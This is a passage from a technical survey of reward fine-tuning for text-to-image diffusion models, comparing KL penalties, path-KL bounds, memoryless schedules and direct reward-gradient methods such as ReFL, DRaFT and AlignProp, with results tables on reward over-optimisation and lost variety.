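$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_0)\Vert p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0)\big)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_t\sim p_\theta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\,\Vert\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\big)\Big].$$

Every term on the right is easy to compute. Both models' steps are Gaussians with the same standard deviation $s_t$, so the divergence at one step is $\lVert\mu_\theta(x_t)-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t)\rVert^2/2s_t^2$. Computing $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ takes one extra call to the original network.

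The sum on the right is the path KL, the divergence between the two models' whole denoising paths. To see how it relates to the divergence between outputs, factor the probability of a path in two orders. Working from the noise towards the image gives the sum above, because both models draw their starting noise from the same Gaussian. Working from the image back to the noise gives the chain rule that Passaro and colleagues write out:

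$$\text{path KL}=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_0)\Vert p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim p_\theta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\,\Vert\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\big)\Big].$$

The last term is the gap in the bound. It measures how differently the two models arrive at the same picture, and it is never negative.

DPOK uses only part of this penalty's gradient. Changing the network alters how far each step diverges from the reference model, and it also alters the noisy images that later steps start from. Fan and colleagues account for only the first effect, for efficiency, and report that this already works well.

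A two-step sampler shows the effect of omitting the term. Suppose that under the reference model, the first step is equally likely to lead to branch A or branch B. Branch A then ends in a picture scoring 1 or 0, also with equal probability, and branch B always ends in a picture scoring 0.5. With $\beta=0.5$, the true optimum of the penalised objective takes branch A 61% of the time, but training without the term settles at 68%. Training without it counts the high scores available through A when updating the first step, but ignores the later departure from the reference model that those scores require. The model therefore drifts further than the objective calls for, with a path KL of 0.29 nats instead of 0.22 (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms).

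### A change that leaves the outputs alone

The gap can be as large as the whole penalty. Take a sampler with a single step, whose "images" are single numbers. It draws the starting noise $x_1$ from a standard Gaussian and computes

$$x_0=a\,x_1+0.6\,\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

With $a=0.8$, the output has variance $0.64+0.36=1$, so it follows a standard Gaussian. Suppose tuning changes $a$ to $-0.8$. The output still follows exactly the same standard Gaussian, and the KL divergence between outputs is zero. But the centre of the step has moved from $0.8x_1$ to $-0.8x_1$, and the path KL is

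$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(1.6\,x_1)^2]}{2\times 0.36}=\frac{2.56}{0.72}\approx 3.56\ \text{nats}.$$

All of it is gap. The tuned model produces the same numbers equally often and only starts from the opposite noise.

For comparison, if $a$ stays at 0.8 and every output shifts by a constant $c$, the path KL is $c^2/0.72$, which reaches 3.56 nats at $c=1.6$. DPOK's penalty is therefore the same for a change that no user could detect and for a shift of every output by 1.6 standard deviations. The true divergence between outputs is zero in the first case and 1.28 nats in the second.

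The weight $\beta$ thus sets the penalty on path changes, and the drift in the outputs depends on how the network changes the paths. A path KL of 2 nats guarantees that the outputs have drifted by at most 2 nats, but the actual drift could be as low as zero.

The same weight also behaves differently from model to model. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) varied the KL weight while tuning two generations of Stable Diffusion on PickScore and HPSv2. The larger model, SDXL, produced high-quality images at a weight of 10, but the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1. Each setting required a separate 32-hour run on an H100 processor. The breakdown may be due more to the smaller network than to the gap, but either way developers have to find the weight by trial and error.

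### The bias from the starting noise

The path penalty can also change which model is optimal. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, identified the reason, which lies in the starting noise. Tuning changes the denoising steps but not the distribution of $x_T$. For each starting noise, the best trade-off between reward and path KL reweights the images reachable from that noise:

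$$p^*(x_0\mid x_T)=\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0\mid x_T)\,e^{r(x_0)/\beta}}{Z(x_T)},\qquad Z(x_T)=\mathbb{E}_{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x_0)/\beta}\mid x_T\big].$$

The normaliser $Z$ depends on the starting noise. A noise that leads mostly to high-scoring images cannot be drawn more often, and dividing by its larger $Z$ removes its advantage. Averaged over all starting noises, the result is therefore generally not the tilted distribution $p_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, the ideal optimum of RLHF.

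In the Gaussian example, with reward $x_0$ and $\beta=1$, the tilted distribution is a Gaussian centred at 1. The path-penalised optimum is a Gaussian centred at only 0.36, because each step can shift its centre only by the variance of the fresh noise it adds. With less fresh noise, the model moves even less. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues point out that naive fine-tuning has no effect in the limit of a deterministic sampler. The starting noise then determines the image, so $Z$ cancels the reward completely and the optimum is the original model for any positive $\beta$.

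Their remedy is to add enough noise during sampling to make the finished image independent of the starting noise. They call this a memoryless schedule. $Z$ is then the same constant for every starting noise, and the path-penalised optimum is exactly the tilted distribution. In the Gaussian example, this means setting $a=0$ and drawing all of $x_0$ from fresh noise. For flow models with the mixing weights used earlier, their formula gives a noise variance per unit of time of

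$$\sigma^2(t)=\frac{2t}{1-t}.$$

The noise added under the memoryless schedule is very large near $t=1$, where it wipes out the starting noise, and falls to zero as the image becomes clean. Uehara and colleagues had found the same bias and corrected it by training a second generative model to supply better starting noise. The memoryless schedule needs no second model.

By the same formula, the noise variance of the original DDPM sampler satisfies the condition in the limit of small steps. Fan and colleagues derived DPOK for that sampler, so the bias should affect DPOK very little. The bias matters for later methods that tune flow models with only a little added noise.

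A memoryless sampler also makes the gap in the chain rule zero at the optimum, because the ideal model reweights finished images without changing the distribution of paths leading to each one. This holds only if the starting noise can keep its original distribution, as it can under a memoryless schedule. Passaro and colleagues cite this property as a reason the path penalty is compatible with their method. The change from 0.8 to −0.8 can still happen during training, but it adds nats to the penalty without increasing the reward, so a perfect optimiser would undo it.

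The training algorithm in *Adjoint Matching* computes the gradient of the reward for a finished image and carries it back along the denoising path. The network then learns by regression to steer each step in that direction. According to *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026), the signal carried back is generally not the true gradient along the path, because the algorithm omits some terms that take a lot of computation. Omitting them does not change the optimum. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues report better realism and prompt consistency than existing methods, higher scores from preference models not used in training, and good diversity.

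### The velocity penalty

Most current methods penalise the squared velocity difference instead. How closely this follows the path KL depends on the weight given to each time. For a memoryless flow model, the formulas of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues lead to

$$\text{path KL}=\int_0^1\frac{1-t}{t}\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t)-v_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t)\rVert^2\,dt.$$

The weight is 9 at $t=0.1$, 1 at $t=0.5$ and 0.11 at $t=0.9$, so the penalty is heavy for changes to nearly clean images and very light for changes to nearly pure noise. A penalty with equal weights at all times is relatively harsher on the early, noisy steps that decide a picture's layout.

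Methods based on the ELBO depart further from the path KL. They add noise to finished images and measure the velocity difference there, instead of on the noisy images that the sampler visited. They also use time weights that Passaro and colleagues call heuristic. In Passaro and colleagues' experiments, the weight is $2t$, which is largest at the noisy end. A penalty of this kind may still restrain the model, but its value no longer bounds the drift in the outputs.

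### DPOK's own results

Fan and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on ImageReward. They first trained a separate model for each of four prompts, such as "A dog on the moon", using 20,000 generated images per model. They compared DPOK with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on a fixed set of images from the original model and weights each by its reward. DPOK's images had higher ImageReward scores on the training prompts and higher aesthetic scores. Eight human raters also preferred its images for quality and match to the prompt.

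The test of the penalty used only one prompt, "A green colored rabbit". Without the penalty, DPOK's model could produce oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes. With it, the model scored well on both ImageReward and the held-out aesthetic score. Adding a penalty to supervised fine-tuning also reduced the visual faults, but generally lowered the ImageReward score. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because the supervised penalty applies only to a fixed set of images, while DPOK's applies to new images the model is currently producing.

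DPOK also reports results from training on larger sets of prompts. On 104 MS-COCO captions, ImageReward rose from 0.22 to 0.55 and the aesthetic score from 5.39 to 5.43. On 183 DrawBench prompts, ImageReward rose from 0.13 to 0.58 and the aesthetic score from 5.31 to 5.35. The reward therefore improved without a fall in the aesthetic score, which was held out from training. These experiments don't show that the penalty was responsible, since the published results include no matching run without it.

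The settings suggest that short training may have protected the tuned models as much as the penalty did. Fan and colleagues multiplied the reward by 10 and the penalty by 0.01, which is equivalent to $\beta=0.001$ in units of ImageReward. For the larger prompt sets, they reduced the penalty tenfold. At $\beta=0.001$, if one picture scores just 0.01 higher than another, the optimum multiplies its relative likelihood by 22,000. A model anywhere near that optimum would produce only the images that ImageReward rates highest, even if they were flawed. The tuned models were probably still far from it when training stopped.

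Staying close to the original model is not always desirable. In one experiment, Stable Diffusion tended to respond to the prompt "Four roses" with pictures related to whiskey, because a whiskey brand has that name. After tuning on ImageReward, the model drew flowers, and its score rose from −0.52 to 1.12. This was a clear improvement that required a large change in the output distribution, and a KL penalty discourages such changes just as it discourages reward hacking.

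### Comparing runs at equal reward

A KL penalty slows the rise of the reward, so after the same number of steps a penalised model has usually had less opportunity to exploit the reward. A fair test compares runs that have reached the same reward. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) made this comparison in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium. They found that the KL penalty "primarily changes the optimization timescale" and that runs with and without it looked similarly hacked once their rewards were comparable. Images fell into recurring styles and colours when preference models supplied the reward, and backgrounds became simple or disappeared when GenEval did.

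Liang and colleagues describe this similarity as qualitative and do not quantify it. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports some results consistent with it for Flow-GRPO, a policy-gradient method for flow models, trained on PickScore. Flow-GRPO reached a PickScore of 23.41 and a held-out ImageReward of 1.24 without a KL penalty, and 23.31 and 1.28 with one. The same paper also contains evidence that a penalty can help. In its sample images, another method, DiffusionNFT, produces fewer blank white backgrounds when it uses a KL penalty of adaptive strength, while the reward stays high.

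The strongest evidence against the claim about pace comes from Passaro and colleagues, who measured drift and variety at matched reward. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with RAM, an ELBO-based method, using several weights for the velocity penalty and three random seeds for each. For one task, rendering text legibly, they compared models when each first reached a reward of 0.96. The Fréchet distance (FID) between the tuned and original models' images was 219 at $\beta=2$ and 138 at $\beta=4$. Variety, measured with the perceptual distance DreamSim, rose from 0.128 to 0.185, against 0.258 for the original model. Training took 1.85 times as long to reach the target with the stronger penalty, but the resulting model was also closer to the original and more varied.

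Raising $\beta$ to 5 added little to this benefit, and at $\beta=6$ training did not reliably reach the target. On GenEval, the choice of $\beta$ made less difference, and some of the differences were no larger than the variation between seeds.

In theory, too, a KL penalty should do more than slow training. The distribution that maximises the penalised objective has the smallest KL divergence possible for its average reward, because any distribution with the same reward and a smaller divergence would do better on that objective. But the smallest drift may not give the best images. If leaving out the background is the smallest change that raises the GenEval score, a KL penalty will favour it over a larger change that keeps the pictures good. This may be why Passaro and colleagues' measurements improved with a stronger penalty while Liang and colleagues saw the same shortcuts. Deng and colleagues'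 comparison of PRDP, which has a KL penalty, with DDPO, which has none, does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the two methods also train the model differently.

### A wrong reward under an exact penalty

An exact KL penalty on finished images would also permit reward hacking. Suppose one in 10,000 of the original model's pictures has a defect that the reward model mistakes for quality, and that these pictures score 1 point more than all others. The exact optimum raises their share of the output to 1.5% at $\beta=0.2$ and to 69% at $\beta=0.1$. Their share reaches half when the score advantage divided by $\beta$ equals $\ln 10{,}000$, or about 9.2. At DPOK's effective weight of 0.001, an undeserved advantage of 0.009 in ImageReward would be enough to reach that share.

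The path KL never understates the drift in the outputs, so the bound itself cannot make the penalty for a hack too small. It can overstate the drift, which penalises harmless changes and, under a low-noise sampler, can keep the optimum closer to the original model, as in the Gaussian example. This does harm indirectly, when developers respond to slow progress by lowering $\beta$. By contrast, DPOK's dropped gradient term and the arbitrary weights of some velocity penalties can make the penalty on real drift too small.

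Most of the reward hacking described here therefore comes from the wrong reward combined with a KL weight too small to counter it. The bound probably contributes to the loss of variety at a given reward, but none of these experiments replaces it with the exact divergence while keeping everything else the same, so the size of its contribution is unknown.

### Penalising only suspicious images

If the reward is wrong for only some images, penalising all of them is unnecessary. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) penalises only those whose reward looks suspicious. An image's uncertainty is the share of other images in the batch that it beats on the training reward, minus the average share that it beats on two other scorers, ImageReward and the aesthetic score. An image that beats 90% of the batch on text rendering but only 20% and 30% on the other two gets an uncertainty of 0.65. The KL penalty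 applies to the most uncertain images, about 10% of the batch.

GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current model whenever the KL divergence passes a threshold, or after a fixed number of steps. A third component multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour among the samples for the same prompt, which favours good images that are unusual.

He and colleagues built this on GRPO, a variant of PPO that scores each image against others for the same prompt. The table shows their results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 training steps on GenEval. HPSv3 is a newer version of HPS, and neither it nor PickScore was used in training.

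| Model | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| KL penalty on all images | 0.81 | 22.5 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity component | 0.95 | 22.1 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| Full GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The ordinary KL penalty kept the held-out scores high, but GenEval reached only 0.81, so this comparison does not show whether the penalty improved training or only reduced it. GARDO and the run without a penalty are easier to compare because their rewards are nearly equal. Selective penalties raised HPSv3 from 6.91 to 8.61, and the diversity component raised it further. With or without that component, the score stayed below the original model's 9.70, so some hacking remained.

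GARDO finds errors in the training reward using two additional reward models that the other runs lack, so this improvement does not show that KL works better in general when applied to fewer images. GARDO also limits drift only since the last reset, so over a long run the model can move any distance from the original in stages.

Universal penalties lowered accuracy in a counting task with one to nine objects. After 2,000 steps, He and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.77 without a penalty, 0.56 at $\beta=0.01$ and 0.41 at $\beta=0.04$. GARDO also reached 0.77. When asked for ten objects, a number absent from training, it succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 28% for the run without a penalty and 1% for the original model.

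### Measuring the penalty on data

DDRL, a method that Ye and colleagues proposed in 2025, reverses the direction of the KL divergence. As Passaro and colleagues describe it, DDRL takes images from a dataset or from the original model and adds an ELBO objective on them to the reward. This penalises the forward KL,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{data}}\Vert p_\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim p_{\mathrm{data}}}[\log p_\theta(x_0)]+\text{constant}.$$

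Replacing the log-likelihood with the ELBO gives an upper bound on the KL divergence, up to the same constant. Training only raises the ELBO of these images, so the penalty avoids the problems caused by lowering it.

The forward KL also responds differently to lost variety. In the earlier example, the original model drew photographs and watercolours equally often. If the tuned model draws 99% photographs, the usual reverse KL is 0.64 nats and the forward KL is 1.61. At 99.9%, they are 0.69 and 2.76. The reverse KL cannot exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, however rare watercolours become, while the forward KL grows without limit. Because the dataset still contains watercolours, training also keeps pushing the model to draw them again.

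Fan and colleagues had already tried a forward KL in 2023, as one of the penalties for supervised fine-tuning. The penalty raised the aesthetic score slightly but did not improve visual quality much, even at a large weight. We can infer little about DDRL from this result, because DDRL combines the penalty with reinforcement learning on new samples.

### Penalising the distribution of outputs

Passaro and colleagues' own method, DFR (Distributional Functional Rewards), adds a term that depends only on the finished images. It chooses a measure of distance between the tuned and original distributions, works out how that distance would change if a particular image became slightly more likely, and adds the result to the image's advantage. This needs samples from both models but no likelihoods. For a distance called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the extra reward is

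$$r_{\mathrm{MMD}}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p_\theta}\lVert x-x'\rVert^b-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\lVert x-y\rVert^b,\qquad 0<b<2.$$

The first average favours images unlike the model's other outputs, and the second favours images close to the original model's. In the Gaussian example with $a=-0.8$, the two averages are equal for every $x$, so the harmless change is not penalised. Passaro and colleagues also tested a version based on Fréchet distance and one that rewards only variety, measured with DreamSim. All three keep the velocity penalty, which stabilises training, and add 3 to 9% to the time per step.

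At matched reward, DFR increased variety by up to 29% and reduced drift by up to 12% compared with tuning the velocity penalty alone. The 29% gain was on GenEval at a score of 0.96, where variety rose from 0.174 to 0.225. The original model had 0.302, so DFR recovered about 40% of the lost variety. This version of DFR was trained to increase DreamSim distance, and the evaluation used a different image encoder from the same DreamSim family, so part of the gain is expected from rewarding variety directly.

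The MMD version is a more independent test because its reward uses no image encoder. It raised variety to 0.196 on the same task. On text rendering, its FID was 125, compared with 137 for the best velocity penalty. ImageReward and PickScore remained comparable, which suggests that the extra variety did not come from worse pictures.

These gains do not measure the harm done by DPOK's bound, because DFR adds a new objective on top of the velocity penalty, and a method with exact likelihoods might benefit from the same addition. DFR also does not correct a wrong reward. Passaro and colleagues acknowledge that it preserves the original model's biases along with its variety. Their measure of drift counts any departure from that model as a loss, even an improvement such as replacing the whiskey with four roses.

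## ReFL and DRaFT: following the reward's gradient without a likelihood

DDPO and DPOK use only the reward's value for each image. But most reward models are neural networks, so one can also compute how the score would change if any pixel changed. Two methods use this information, the reward's gradient, to train the generator directly. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced reward feedback learning (ReFL) along with the reward model that shares the paper's name. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct reward fine-tuning (DRaFT).

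Xu and colleagues chose to follow the reward's gradient because diffusion models give no likelihood for their outputs. Neither ReFL nor DRaFT uses an importance ratio, an ELBO or a sum of step probabilities. If likelihood surrogates were the main cause of reward hacking, these methods should largely avoid it.

### The chain of gradients

Take a deterministic sampler whose steps have the form $x_{k-1}=F_\theta(x_k)$. The starting noise and the weights $\theta$ determine the finished image, so the reward is an ordinary function of the weights, and the chain rule gives its derivative:

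$$\frac{dr(x_0)}{d\theta}=\sum_{k=1}^{T}\nabla r(x_0)^{\top}\,J_1J_2\cdots J_{k-1}\,\frac{\partial F_\theta(x_k)}{\partial\theta},\qquad J_j=\frac{\partial x_{j-1}}{\partial x_j}.$$

The reward model's gradient $\nabla r(x_0)$ is the direction in which changing the finished image would raise its score. The matrices $J$ carry this direction back to step $k$, and the last factor converts it into a change of weights. Averaged over starting noises, the sum is the exact gradient of the average reward for that sampler, a kind DDPO cannot train.

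Computing the whole sum takes a lot of memory because backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every network layer at every step. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) puts the requirement at about 20 gigabytes for one step of Stable Diffusion and one terabyte for 50 steps. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, halved this. Gradient checkpointing, which stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the rest, brought it down to 15 gigabytes, so full backpropagation fits on one processor with about twice the computation per update. Still, *ImageReFL* (2025) notes that most implementations keep gradients out of the early steps because of the resources required.

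DRaFT-K keeps only the gradient terms for the last $K$ steps. DRaFT-LV, for "low variance", refines the $K=1$ case. It adds a little noise to the finished image, denoises it in a single step and also uses the reward gradient from that step. With two such repeats per image, it learned about twice as fast as DRaFT-1 for 10% more computation. AlignProp, by Prabhudesai and colleagues, draws $K$ at random between 0 and 50 for every update.

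ReFL stops the sampler early, at a random point in the last 10 of 40 steps, and jumps straight to a guess of the final image. In the notation used earlier for flow models, the guess is

$$\hat{x}_0=x_t-t\,v_\theta(x_t,t),$$

and the gradient passes through this one network call. The guess approximates the average of all clean images that could lie behind $x_t$. At high noise this average is a blur, unlike anything the reward model saw in training. Xu and colleagues followed the ImageReward scores of such guesses for one prompt with different starting noises. All the scores were low for the first 15 steps, and good and bad images became clearly distinguishable only after step 30. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, reach a matching conclusion from theory: gradients taken from one-step guesses have little variance but a severe bias at the noisy steps.

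### What truncation favours

Truncation started as a way to save computation, but Clark and colleagues found that it also raised the reward. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 for 10,000 updates, starting from a score of 0.270. The score reached 0.303 with backpropagation through all 50 sampling steps, compared with 0.343 for $K=10$, 0.350 for $K=5$ and 0.347 for $K=1$. DRaFT-LV reached 0.354 and ReFL reached 0.343.

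The long chains did badly because their gradients exploded. If each matrix $J$ stretched the signal by 10%, 49 of them would multiply it by 107. Capping the size of the gradient helped the full chain, but it still did worse than shorter ones. For $K$ above 30, the gradient was also nearly perpendicular to the one for $K=1$.

Prabhudesai and colleagues found the opposite with AlignProp, which scored 0.291 with $K=1$, 0.314 with $K=10$ and 0.330 with random $K$ on the same scale. Xu and colleagues likewise report that using only the last step made training very unstable. The training lengths and prompts differed, and Clark and colleagues' score for $K=1$ is higher than any of AlignProp's, so the disagreement may come more from the settings than from truncation.

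Prabhudesai and colleagues switched off their tuned model's LoRA weights for different ranges of steps and confirmed that the early steps mainly determine what a picture shows, while the late steps mainly determine its fine detail. Following a gradient that covers only the last steps therefore raises the reward by changing detail in a picture whose composition is already settled, so one would expect the tuned model to learn new textures but keep its old layouts.

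That expectation is only partly right, because the same weights are used at every step, so training through the last few steps also changes the earlier ones. Clark and colleagues found that LoRA weights trained this way had to be active for at least 10 to 20 steps to change the images much, and that using them early in sampling also mattered. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* shows six images of an astronaut on a rainbow unicorn, generated from six starting noises by the larger model SDXL after tuning with $K=1$ on PickScore. The poses and backgrounds had lost their variety, although no gradient had reached the steps that determine them.

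### Collapse without a surrogate

Clark and colleagues used DRaFT to train a model for a higher aesthetic score, prompting it with the 45 animal names that Black and colleagues had used for DDPO. DRaFT raised the score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. The images improved at first, but the model then collapsed to producing very similar pictures with high scores.

Other rewards left marks of their own:

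- HPSv2 made pictures more colourful and less photographic.
- Models tuned on preference scores sometimes drew elaborate detail when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.
- A reward for images that compress badly filled them with high-frequency texture, and one octopus grew more than eight arms.
- The CLIP score rose as intended, but image quality declined after many updates.

Clark and colleagues tried to restore variety in two ways. They applied dropout to the aesthetic predictor, randomly switching off up to 95% of its units during training, but the model still collapsed. They also rewarded perceptual distance between the images in a batch, which made the images more varied but overly stylised and lowered their aesthetic score. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs* explains that dropout failed because the predictor, averaged over the random switching, is just another fixed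 reward with its own highest-scoring image.

Clark and colleagues attributed the collapse to deficiencies in the rewards. But without a KL penalty, optimising even a flawless reward pushes the model towards a single image per prompt. The missing penalty therefore explains the lost variety within a prompt, while errors such as an octopus with extra arms come from flaws in the reward.

When Prabhudesai and colleagues trained AlignProp by backpropagating through all 50 steps, without truncation or a likelihood surrogate, the model produced the same image for every prompt within two epochs. They attribute this collapse to over-optimization of the reward and introduced random truncation to prevent it. Exploding gradients may have sped up the collapse, but DRaFT collapsed even with short gradients. Severe reward hacking therefore requires neither an approximate likelihood nor a truncated gradient,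 though surrogates could still worsen it in methods that use them.

Clark and colleagues remedied milder over-optimization by multiplying the LoRA weights by a number below 1 after training, which moves the model part of the way back to the original. With HPSv2 as the training reward and PickScore as the held-out score, scaling gave a better trade-off than stopping early or adding a KL penalty. But their penalty compared the fine-tuned and original models only at the last denoising step, which left out most of the path KL, so this result is weak evidence against KL penalties in general.

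### Do direct gradients hack more than policy gradients?

*Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest early comparison. Zhang and colleagues used ReFL, DRaFT-LV and their own variant of DDPO to tune Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward, with 1.5 million prompts from real users, until the reward levelled off. The models tuned with ReFL and DRaFT-LV often produced over-detailed images with high-frequency noise. Zhang and colleagues hypothesised that direct access to the reward model's gradients makes these methods more prone to hacking.

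A plausible mechanism is familiar from adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that fool a classifier. Suppose the reward has a slope of 0.001 in each of the 786,432 numbers that make up a 512-by-512 picture. Changing every number by 0.001 in the favourable direction raises the reward by 0.79, although hardly anyone could see the difference. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the reward by only 0.0009. One backward pass through the reward model computes the favourable direction, whereas a policy-gradient method has to estimate it from the scores of random variations, which takes far more samples.

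This is a difference in speed, though. For a sampler that adds noise, the direct gradient and the policy gradient have the same expected value, so enough policy-gradient training would move the model in the same direction. Lee and colleagues generalize this by writing ReFL, DRaFT and DDPO as regressions whose target is the original model plus a reward-based correction, which the methods estimate differently. The direct estimates are less noisy and more biased at the noisy steps.

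The results of Zhang and colleagues on user prompts look like support for the hypothesis:

| Model | ImageReward (trained) | Aesthetic score | Human preference rank among tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.170 | 5.783 | – |
| Policy gradient | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| ReFL | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |

DRaFT and the policy gradient reached nearly the same reward, but only DRaFT ended with a lower aesthetic score than the original model. However, the policy-gradient run also trained on ordinary captioned images with the usual denoising loss, and the DRaFT run did not. Those images came from a collection that Zhang and colleagues had filtered for high aesthetic scores, so this extra loss could by itself raise the aesthetic score, which was supposed to be held out. When they removed the loss, their own model became prone to grainy artefacts and lost realism,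 much like the models it was meant to outperform.

ReFL produced noisy images even with the extra loss. It also reached a far higher ImageReward score, so the noise may simply come from optimizing the reward further. In the original ReFL experiments, Xu and colleagues trained for one epoch, and raters preferred the tuned model to the untuned one in 59% of comparisons on real user prompts.

AlignProp offers some evidence against the hypothesis. Prabhudesai and colleagues used AlignProp and DDPO to train models on the HPSv2 reward, then asked raters to compare the images. The raters preferred AlignProp's images 82% of the time for quality and 64% for match to the prompt, even though its direct gradients had raised the reward much further. On new prompts, AlignProp raised the HPSv2 score from 0.286 to 0.332, while DDPO raised it only to 0.293. Because DDPO barely improved on the original model's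 score, the comparison does not show how the two methods would differ at equal reward.

Policy gradients also produce severe hacking if they run long enough. DDPO's longer run on the aesthetic score, described earlier, ended with similar images for every animal, the same failure that DRaFT reached much sooner. The evidence supports the claim that direct gradients hack faster. Showing that they hack worse would require comparing held-out scores at the same reward, with the same penalty and extra training data, and none of these papers did that.

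### Sharp peaks in the reward

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, tested the idea of adversarial directions more directly, in work published at the computer-vision conference CVPR. They reasoned that a reward is least trustworthy where it is steep, since a small change to the image then produces a large change in score. They measure sharpness as the largest drop in reward within a small distance $\rho$ of a generated image:

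$$S=\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x)-\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert<\rho}r(x+\delta)\Big].$$

Finding the exact minimum would take a lot of computation, so the method approximates it with a single step of length $\rho$ against the reward's gradient. For small $\rho$, sharpness is then roughly $\rho$ times the length of the gradient.

They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DRaFT on HPSv2 and recorded sharpness and two held-out scores throughout training. Sharpness correlated with PickScore at −0.80 and with ImageReward at −0.67. This fits their hypothesis, but anything that rises steadily during training would correlate negatively with a score that falls. PickScore is also a less independent check than it seems, because it and HPSv2 adapt the same CLIP model, while ImageReward builds on a different network.

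The proposed remedy, RSA-FT, is better evidence because it intervenes on sharpness. It trains on a flattened reward, the lowest score in the neighbourhood of each image, so an image on a narrow peak no longer scores highly. It also flattens the reward with respect to the generator's weights. Before each update, it shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the reward and computes the gradient there. The reward model stays unchanged. Each form of flattening helped alone, and the two together worked best. The table shows results on the HPSv2 test prompts, with HPS as the trained reward.

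| Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 20.67 | 0.126 |
| DRaFT-LV, flattened | 28.28 | 20.91 | 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp, flattened | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| ReFL, flattened | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.903 |

Flattening raised both the held-out scores and the trained reward, which a method that only slowed training could not do. This is a stronger result than many KL penalties achieve. It is less clear that flattening reduced hacking, because there was little to reduce. In this table, only AlignProp's PickScore fell below the original model's, and ReFL improved both held-out scores without any flattening. AlignProp's trained reward rose seven points with flattening, which suggests that ordinary AlignProp had hardly learned the task and that flattening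 improved its optimisation.

Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare images from the larger models SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3. Participants preferred the flattened versions in 57 to 65% of comparisons on looks and 57 to 68% on match to the prompt. Kim and Sim consider this study too small for firm conclusions. They leave policy gradients for future work, so their paper does not show whether policy gradients find fewer sharp peaks than direct gradients do.

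### Mixing the original and tuned models

Flattening changes the training. Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG), which *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs* introduces, leaves an over-optimised model as it is and changes the sampling. At every denoising step it blends the predictions of the original and the tuned model:

$$v_{\mathrm{mix}}(x_t,t)=\gamma(t)\,v_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t)+\big(1-\gamma(t)\big)\,v_\theta(x_t,t),\qquad \gamma(1)=1,\quad \gamma(0)=0.$$

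AIG uses the original model at the start, when the layout forms, and gradually shifts to the tuned model for the details. Scaled LoRA weights and ordinary KL penalties restrain the model equally at every step, so they also weaken the tuned style in the final steps, where it reduces variety only slightly. Barceló and colleagues had tried the opposite order with DDPO, using the tuned model first, and most of the tuning's effect remained. AIG deliberately removes the tuned model's early influence.

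The paper compares the three remedies on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, each tuned with DRaFT-1 on PickScore or HPSv2. Varying the strength of each remedy traces a curve of reward against variety. An ideal method would keep DRaFT's full reward and the original model's full variety. For both generators tuned on PickScore, AIG's curve came closest to this ideal on all the measures. At a given reward, neither KL penalties nor scaled LoRA weights gave more variety. Users can also pick a point on AIG's curve without retraining.

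The variety measures compare 50 of the tuned model's images for each of 40 prompts with the original model's images. Because FID also counts improvements in style as drift, the paper adds a spectral distance, which compares the spread of the two sets of images and ignores their centres. Scaling the LoRA weights came close to AIG on FID but did worse on the spectral distance and on recall, the share of the original model's range that the tuned model still covers.

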